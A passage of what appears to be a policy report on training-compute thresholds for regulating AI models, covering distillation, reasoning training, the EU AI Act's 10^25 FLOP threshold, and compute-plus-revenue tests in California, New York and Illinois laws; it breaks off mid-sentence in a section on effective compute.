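The large returns from reasoning training may not last. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to matching it in less than half a year, after which it could grow only as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that progress on long software tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If so, total compute, including post-training, may again become a somewhat better guide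 to capability, because developers could no longer get such large gains from a small amount of additional compute.

*Distillation* creates a different problem, because much of the relevant compute is used to train and run another model. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A full count would include the compute used to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student. Epoch AI points out that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

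Distillation also affects the evidence on efficiency. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then training the result to imitate the original. The larger model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took

6 × (15 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

That is nearly six times the compute of Flan-UL2, the model that Minitron matched in the MMLU-Pro study with a fiftieth of the compute. Training a capable student takes little compute once a good teacher model exists, but this doesn't show that developers could have trained such a student from scratch with so little.

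Developers also use compute to prepare for training. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the training text for its phi-4 model. Writing that text took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget, an unusually large share. The Chinese company Moonshot had models generate practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. Developers may also train separate *reward models*, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers gave such graders much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Adding up pre-training and post-training compute leaves out most of this work.

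Users can get more out of a finished model by giving it tools or more time, neither of which changes its training compute. OpenAI's o3 does substantially better with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programming assistant by connecting it to files and other software. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut inference compute by a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times more compute in training. Conversely, a model trained with far less compute could make up some of the difference by using more compute on each answer.

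### How developers divide their compute

The leading developers publish too little for outsiders to say how much of a late-2026 frontier model's compute went into each stage. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reviewed what was known, found little data on training compute for models since 2024, and asked companies to release post-training figures. The scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which would show how much capability each additional operation adds, also remain largely unpublished.

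According to the review, the final training run uses only a small share of a developer's research and development compute. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, are similar. Experiments mainly help developers find better methods, so excluding their compute is not necessarily a fault in the proxy. But two models with the same final training compute may owe their quality to very different amounts of research.

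OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models as coders had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute could speed up the discovery of better methods without adding to the next model's training compute.

In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Designers similarly kept improving processors after clock speeds stalled. Bengio and colleagues conclude that improvements increasingly come from the stages after initial training, but that more compute for initial training still makes models better.

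### Finding the frontier or marking a fixed level

A compute threshold can still help find frontier models because models differ so much in compute. In the MMLU-Pro data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. Efficiency also varies among a single developer's models, typically by up to about 41-fold. That is too little to offset the 1,321-fold difference, but enough to make compute a poor way to rank two models whose totals differ by a factor of five.

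Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, so a threshold can help identify which models deserve a closer look. It warns that a threshold could become less useful even for this as the officially counted compute accounts for less of a model's capability. If training compute stopped growing, the threshold would lose less of its usefulness at first, because the leading models would still be above it.

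Compute is much worse at marking a fixed level of capability. A threshold meant to track the frontier has to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown about four- to fivefold a year, while one meant to mark the same capability has to fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, even on the older estimate of efficiency gains. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, after three years they would be near 10^27 and 5 × 10^23, more than a thousandfold apart.

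The lower threshold would also lead to more errors of both kinds. At 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it would cover Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model that runs on a laptop. It would still miss a model distilled from a much stronger one if the rule counted only the compute used to train the smaller model.

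## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The Act defines these models by their capabilities, but in practice developers determine whether a model is covered by adding up its training compute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is covered unless its developer can show otherwise.

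### How Article 51 works

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission is supposed to assess high-impact capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks, but in its 2025 guidelines it left the choice of tools to later rules. Until those rules exist, classification depends mainly on the compute threshold, because the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

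The developer then has to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission, the developer must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork but not from these duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

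A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. Large training runs take months of planning, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run and report it to two significant figures. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting, because the Commission treats all its later work on the model as part of the same model. For example, a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if the developer later adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training.

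A developer that notifies the Commission can argue that its model does not belong in the class. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for exemption, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks the developer has to manage.

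The Commission assesses whether a model has high-impact capabilities by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The standard for high-impact capabilities therefore rises as the frontier advances, even though the threshold is fixed. In 2023, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP was probably among the most advanced in the world. A developer that notified the Commission of such a model in late 2026 would have a good case for exemption, since the largest known training run used over thirty times as much compute. As the threshold falls further behind the frontier, the Commission may have to decide more cases individually, which a simple threshold was meant to avoid.

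The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. This correction is harder to use than the exemption because developers have to report only models above the threshold, so the Commission or the panel must first notice that a model below it is unusually capable.

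### The lower threshold and modified models

The Commission's indicator of 10^23 FLOP determines which developers have the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. It applies to models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. The Commission based the figure on eight unnamed models of very roughly a billion parameters, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the indicator. The Commission had proposed a lower value but raised it after deciding that models trained by academic groups and non-profits for research were unrepresentative.

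Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies another developer's model can become responsible for the result if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a relative test treats small and large models alike. A company that can't find out or estimate the original training compute instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

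That substitute can be much stricter. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP on changes before it becomes the provider, while a company that doesn't know can use only a thirtieth of that. Companies that build on a model can therefore take on a provider's duties because the original developer kept its training compute secret.

The one-third test would also miss some important modifications. DeepSeek's reasoning training greatly raised R1-Zero's mathematics score with about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had trained DeepSeek's base model in the same way, its compute use would have stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still hold that company responsible, because the Commission's underlying criterion is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It expects few modifications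 to reach the threshold for now and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

### What counts as cumulative compute

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that AI models produce). In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose a more precise definition, which counts any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. It excludes work that other developers could reuse, such as producing a standard dataset.

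AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part of their definition matters. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search possible continuations and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the compute. Language models learn in a similar way when they practise on problems and then train on their own attempts.

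The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, set a broad general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. But the Commission leaves out several large items:

- testing and other purely diagnostic work
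- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training the reward models that grade a model's answers
- training the teacher model in distillation

The last exclusion can make a big difference. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 1 trillion tokens of text, then trains a student model of 70 billion parameters on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six:

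(2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^12) + (6 × 70 × 10^9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's total is about an eighth of the threshold, although its teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Even if the developer had the teacher generate ten times as much text and discarded nine-tenths of it, the total would be only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Excluding the teacher's training compute is practical, since one teacher can help train many students and another company may keep that figure secret. But the exclusion keeps many distilled models below the threshold, including some that may be nearly as capable as their teachers.

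Erben and colleagues also want developers to estimate compute from both the hardware and the parameter count, then take the geometric mean (the square root of the product). If the hardware estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the parameter estimate is 8.6 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission lets developers choose either method, so this model could fall above or below the threshold.

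Under both approaches, an operation counts the same however many bits its numbers have. American export rules, by contrast, multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can often perform twice as many operations per second on the same chips, and so reach the EU's threshold sooner.

To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of total compute. This exemption is reasonable for measuring compute but less so for judging capability, because the training that made R1 a reasoning model used only about that share.

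### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It thinks 22 more fall below that level but can't rule out that they reached it. Its list ends in mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026. Epoch does not count different versions of the same base model separately.

Most of the estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish their compute. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative. For several others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. For GPT-4.5, Epoch estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the figure Mertens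 and colleagues used in their study of 809 models.

Some models appear to be on the wrong side of the threshold for their capability. Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which puts it below the threshold, but it scored slightly higher on MMLU than Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which took 1.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 is also below the threshold, but it roughly matched GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took more than ten times as much compute. Epoch also thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold.

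The number of large models is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. Its central scenario has about 10 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection for 2027 ranges from about 10 with lower-than-expected investment to 80 with rapid investment growth. Many smaller models would also exceed the EU's threshold.

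### Pressure to move the threshold both ways

The threshold is about half the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is about 2% of the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because spending has risen, many models that are no longer close to the frontier are now above the threshold.

Rising efficiency has the opposite effect, because a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match models that once required more. Raising the threshold to drop outdated models would also exempt more of these efficient ones.

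Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same capabilities, but better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The phrase "state of the art" and the definition of high-impact capabilities both suggest the second aim.

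The Commission can make the change by a delegated act, without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, did not change the figure. In late November, the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign that it had changed by early December.

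Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model with a particular level of capability. In 2025 they advised raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Officials would consider how many models it covered, how much recent models had improved and how quickly efficiency was rising.

Part of their argument is that regulators can examine only a limited number of models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. With 10 to 20 models to examine, that is about two to four people per model, but with 200, each person would have to cover five or six models.

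A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have kept the number between 10 and 20 for long. Of the 25 models with a compute figure in Epoch's 2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, though some of the eight without a figure may too. If the number grows from 10 to 30 in a year, as Epoch projected, it will reach 20 in less than eight months, so the regular reviews matter more than the new figure.

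Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also index the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch's central scenario, about 11 notable models a year would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, which is far more manageable than 200. But its other scenarios range from 3 to 56, so even an indexed threshold could catch many more models than planned.

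An indexed threshold would also make each developer's duties depend on its rivals' training runs. If one company carried out a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10^26 and most other developers would fall below it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could reduce this problem by tying the threshold to the general growth trend rather than the largest run. Either version would release older models from the extra duties as training runs grew, even if those models were as dangerous as before. This may be acceptable if society has learned to cope with what the older models can do. Erben and colleagues give such adaptation as a reason to raise the threshold over time.

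### Whether compute is a good first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that fixed thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. She points out that lawmakers never justified choosing 10^25 FLOP over a larger or smaller number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Models far below the threshold already produce toxic text and leak memorised data. She also warns that developers can exploit vague rules about which compute counts towards the threshold.

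Much of Hooker's evidence on performance concerns parameter counts. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. But a smaller model may have used more compute than a larger one, as Llama 3 8B did compared with GPT-3, so this comparison can't show that compute is a poor guide to capability. Nemotron and DeepSeek-V3 support her argument better, because their developers published enough information to calculate how much compute the models used. The Commission's guidelines have since addressed part of her complaint about vague rules, but they leave a large gap on distillation.

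Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for. They accept that compute is an even cruder proxy for risk than for capability. They would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators examine and which developers have to study their models' risks. Such a filter has to work before anyone can test the model, and compute is one of the few useful measures available that early.

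Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with measures of performance in a risk index. The percentile would adjust automatically as training runs grew, but regulators would have to decide which models to include. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it considered 156 of them notable. The top 5% would be 16 models from the full list or 8 from the notable ones. Measures of performance could not replace compute as an early filter, because nobody can measure a model's performance before training it.

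The AI Act only partly follows Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter. Developers above the threshold take on the full set of systemic-risk duties at once, and these remain in force while the Commission considers a request for exemption. However, the steps they must take to reduce risks depend on what their evaluations find. The developer of a harmless model would still have to test and secure it, but might need few further safeguards.

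Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to manipulate has weakened since 2024. They cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. The Act counts post-training compute, which they had advised against, but that compute can be small even when the gain in capability is large. A developer could therefore improve a model a great deal while keeping it below the threshold.

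They also argue that outsiders, such as cloud companies, can check a developer's compute without seeing its trade secrets. The Joint Research Centre study, which Heim co-wrote a year later, is more cautious. Cloud companies have useful records, but regulators may lack the legal power to demand them, and the companies may resist to protect their customers' confidentiality. Developers with their own data centres don't need a cloud company. The study concludes that thorough verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

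Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This could expose some false reports, but it would also cast suspicion on efficient developers. Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's efficient models could match its inefficient ones with about a fortieth of the compute.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold spares small companies, because compute tracks cost. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that price per FLOP, training a model at the threshold would cost roughly $10 million. That is still more than most small companies can afford, but the cost will fall as chips improve, which Heim and Koessler give as a reason to raise the threshold over time.

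In 2024 Hooker expected the EU's threshold to affect only a handful of models, and a year later Epoch counted 33. This supports her argument that a fixed number soon becomes outdated, but Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold. Regulators can still use compute to require the biggest spenders to report before they train a model. But raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would increase the number of capable models below it that the Commission has to find by itself.

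## American thresholds: compute combined with company revenue

The main American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Laws in California, New York and Illinois combine it with a second threshold, based on the developer's annual revenue. Only companies that exceed both face the heaviest duties.

### The executive order of 2023

The figure dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about their plans for training very large models, how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and how the models performed in adversarial tests. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That was nearly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so few if any models at the time can have exceeded it.

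The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10^23, a thousandth of the general one. Such a model might help someone design a pathogen without having the broad abilities that make language models so expensive to train.

The order also required owners to report any data centre with a fast internal network and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Such a data centre would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of its peak. The order did not specify how many bits each number in these operations should have. Reaching the theoretical peak takes about 100,000 H100 chips with 16-bit numbers, but only half as many with 8-bit numbers.

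The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these provisional figures with more detailed technical conditions and update those regularly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

### SB 1047's cost test

California's legislature had meanwhile used the same figure in a bill, SB 1047, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. According to the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the bill covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

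Whether the cost test mattered depended on the price of computing. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need

10^26 / (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

to reach the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so the model would meet both conditions. At $1 an hour it costs only $70 million, and a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The two tests coincide at about $1.43 an hour.

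As computing became cheaper, the cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold without any action by officials. This suits a rule meant to find the biggest spenders, but not one meant to mark a fixed level of capability.

From January 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's compute figures but not its $100 million figure, which would have risen with inflation, according to Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

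### One definition in three states

A year later, on 29 September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which has no cost test. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reasoning training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

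A frontier model must also have been trained on a broad dataset and be adaptable to many tasks. This seems to exclude most specialised biology models, however much compute they use, so SB 53 has no equivalent of the executive order's lower threshold for them.

Anyone who trains a frontier model is a *frontier developer*. A frontier developer is also a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

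Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

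The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It also explicitly covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the general threshold.

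Neither test took effect. When Hochul signed the Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations without being specific enough, and said she had agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mentions distillation.

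Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue figures and requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The three laws share one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

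| Rule | Status | Compute test | Later training | Money test | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequences | not specified | none | Commerce Secretary sets new figures |
| SB 1047 | vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | separate test at 3 × 10^25 and $10 million | training cost above $100 million | agency can change compute figures from 2027 |
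| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | included | revenue above $500 million | yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | from January 2027 | 10^26 | included | revenue above $500 million | yearly report from 2028 may recommend changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | from January 2027 | 10^26 | included | revenue above $500 million | yearly report from 2029 may recommend changes |

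Officials have less control over the threshold than they did under the executive order or would have had under SB 1047. In all three states they can recommend a new figure, but only the legislature can enact it. Congress caused a similar problem for export controls in the 1990s when it wrote the 2,000 MTOPS limit into a statute.

Illinois's first report is due in January 2029. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, a result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 6 × 10^23 by then. The legislature could act sooner, but no one is required to advise it to. A separate Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have required a state department to review the definitions.

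### Who has to comply

A company with $5 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations has all the duties of a large frontier developer. If it then trains a separate, smaller model on the first one's outputs, using 5 × 10^24 operations, the smaller model is not a frontier model. The company does not have to publish a report on the smaller model or cover it in its risk plan, even if the two models are almost equally capable.

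The result might be different if the company made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and retraining it, as Nvidia did with Minitron. That looks like a material modification of an earlier model, in which case the compute from the original training run would count too.

A start-up with little revenue that uses investors' money to train a model of the same size is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It only has to publish the short reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even these duties may be hard to enforce, because the New York State Senate's text provides civil penalties only for large frontier developers. A late version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill had the same limit.

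The revenue test also works with a delay. A company whose revenue grows from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

A small company that distils a capable model with 5 × 10^24 operations has no duties under these thresholds. Even training DeepSeek-V3 used only about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. New York's original distillation provision would not have changed this for most small companies, because it applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on training frontier models. It would mainly have covered those developers' smaller models.

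A company with high revenue is still exempt if its best model took less than 10^26 operations to train. Meta's largest model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25. Laws like these would have placed no duties on Meta that year, although its revenue was far above $500 million.

Adding a revenue test doesn't help identify dangerous models that used little compute. Like the 2022 export rule for AI chips, these laws impose their full duties only when two conditions are met, so the second condition can only exempt companies from those duties. This reduces false positives, but it also creates new false negatives, because the full duties don't apply to a dangerous model above the compute threshold if its developer has too little revenue.

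The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may be needed then.

### The case for regulating the company

Some critics of compute thresholds would base regulation mainly on the developer. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, gave one reason in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute costs money, so developers already try to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to. By contrast, companies generally want to grow even when regulation gets stricter with size, as it does for American banks, although such rules create some bad incentives.

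Ball also saw the dilemma the EU faces with its fixed threshold. Raising the threshold as frontier models used more compute would limit it to the largest companies, which he thought already took safety seriously, but keeping it near 10^26 would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight.

Ball's claim about costs is more convincing for companies behind the frontier than for those at it. The leading developers make training more efficient, but they have mostly used the savings to build better models, and the largest training runs have kept growing. A smaller company trying to match last year's best model has more reason to keep total costs down. His example of progress, a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters, has the same weakness as Hooker's comparison of parameter counts.

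The essay recommended adapting existing law and developing voluntary standards, with compute thresholds used at most for reporting. It did not propose a company-based test, but in 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that duties should depend on the company, for example on how much it spends on AI research and development.

Research spending includes much that training compute leaves out, such as failed experiments and the training of teacher models. A company that spends billions on research and then trains an efficient model with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed a spending threshold but not the states' compute threshold. Duties that apply to the whole company can also cover its security and its use of unreleased models.

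But research spending is a cost too, so Ball's objection to compute applies to it in a weaker form. Competition pushes companies to spend more, but a company near the threshold could classify some research as product development or buy it from a contractor. A spending test would also miss a small company that distils someone else's model, because the other company paid for most of the research. New York's original test of $100 million in total compute costs was a partial spending test, since it added up spending on several frontier models but apparently not on experiments.

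### What the California report advised

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compare four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's measured performance, or its impact once in use. They advise choosing the kind that best fits the rule's purpose, then checking how early a company can know whether it qualifies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

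The report says that legislators should not use training compute alone. Its reasons include algorithmic progress, distillation, and the fact that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, it treats a compute threshold as a first filter at most, and it recommends that legislators be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

The paper casts equal doubt on general measures of company size. These could miss small companies with influential models, for which it gives DeepSeek as an example. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may count as small by number of employees. Size measures could also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

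SB 53 came three months after the report and combines the two measures the report warned about, compute and company revenue. The combination answers one of the report's objections, since a big retailer that is only experimenting with AI will not have trained a model with 10^26 operations. It does not address small companies with capable models. The law also adopts a weaker form of the report's advice on flexibility. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider how early and easily coverage can be determined and whether outsiders can verify it. But the law only requires the department to review the definitions, not to consider whether a different kind of measure would work better.

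Revenue is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A company can earn $600 million from advertising alone, and a company with no revenue can have a model that helps people make weapons. A revenue test does make sense as a way to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department, and Bommasani and colleagues accept it for that purpose. It works poorly for start-ups that have raised billions of dollars, because they can afford to comply long before they have much revenue.

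### Splitting a company or a training run

Developers could try to stay below the revenue threshold by putting their AI work in a separate company. The affiliate rule prevents this if the new company is a subsidiary, because its parent's revenue counts too. But the rule only covers companies linked by control. If a rich company pays for a laboratory's training runs and holds a minority stake that gives it no control, its revenue does not count towards the laboratory's total.

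New York requires privately held large frontier developers to disclose who owns 5% or more of them, which could help officials spot such arrangements. But a laboratory that stays below the revenue threshold does not have to file the disclosure, so officials would not get the information when they most need it.

Developers might also divide the training between companies. In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, but neither company passed it individually, so on the wording alone neither is a frontier developer. The same wording sensibly excludes a small firm that makes minor changes to someone else's large model. New York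 and Illinois define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should cover companies that agree to divide a training run.

The wording allows for these cases, but none is known to have occurred. Ball warned that thresholds would encourage developers to use less compute, but he named no company that had changed its plans because of one. The California report gives no example either. Its closest evidence is from an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few reported anything.

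The incentive to avoid the state laws is also fairly weak. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large, and most of the duties are to publish documents. A developer that held back a training run to avoid these duties could lose far more by falling behind its competitors. The incentive would be stronger if legislators attached stricter duties to the same thresholds.

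Outsiders would struggle to detect avoidance. The study of Japanese cars could detect bunching because official weights were available for more than a thousand models a year. Only a few dozen AI models are anywhere near 10^26 operations, and some estimates of their compute are off by a factor of two, so a model built to stay at 9 × 10^25 could look the same as one at 1.8 × 10^26. New York will have to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosures. If a company with a leading model and well over $500 million in revenue is missing from the list, officials will at least have a reason to ask how much compute the model took.

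## Proposed replacements: capability tests, combined scores, inference compute and reach

Compute thresholds and revenue tests are based on the resources behind a model. Other proposed tests would measure what a model can do, how much compute it uses when it runs, or how many people use it. For each, a regulator would want to know whether the figure is available before training or release, whether outsiders can check it, how easily a developer could manipulate it, how long it would stay useful, and whether it tracks capability or harm.

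### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute as before and gets three times as much out of each operation, so its effective compute rises ninefold. A fixed FLOP threshold stops marking the same capability mainly because methods improve, and effective compute adjusts for that improvement.

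Developers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from performance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase as an improvement equal to training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Since halving the loss above the unavoidable minimum takes about 90 times the compute, a new model with 20% less of this loss than the baseline has

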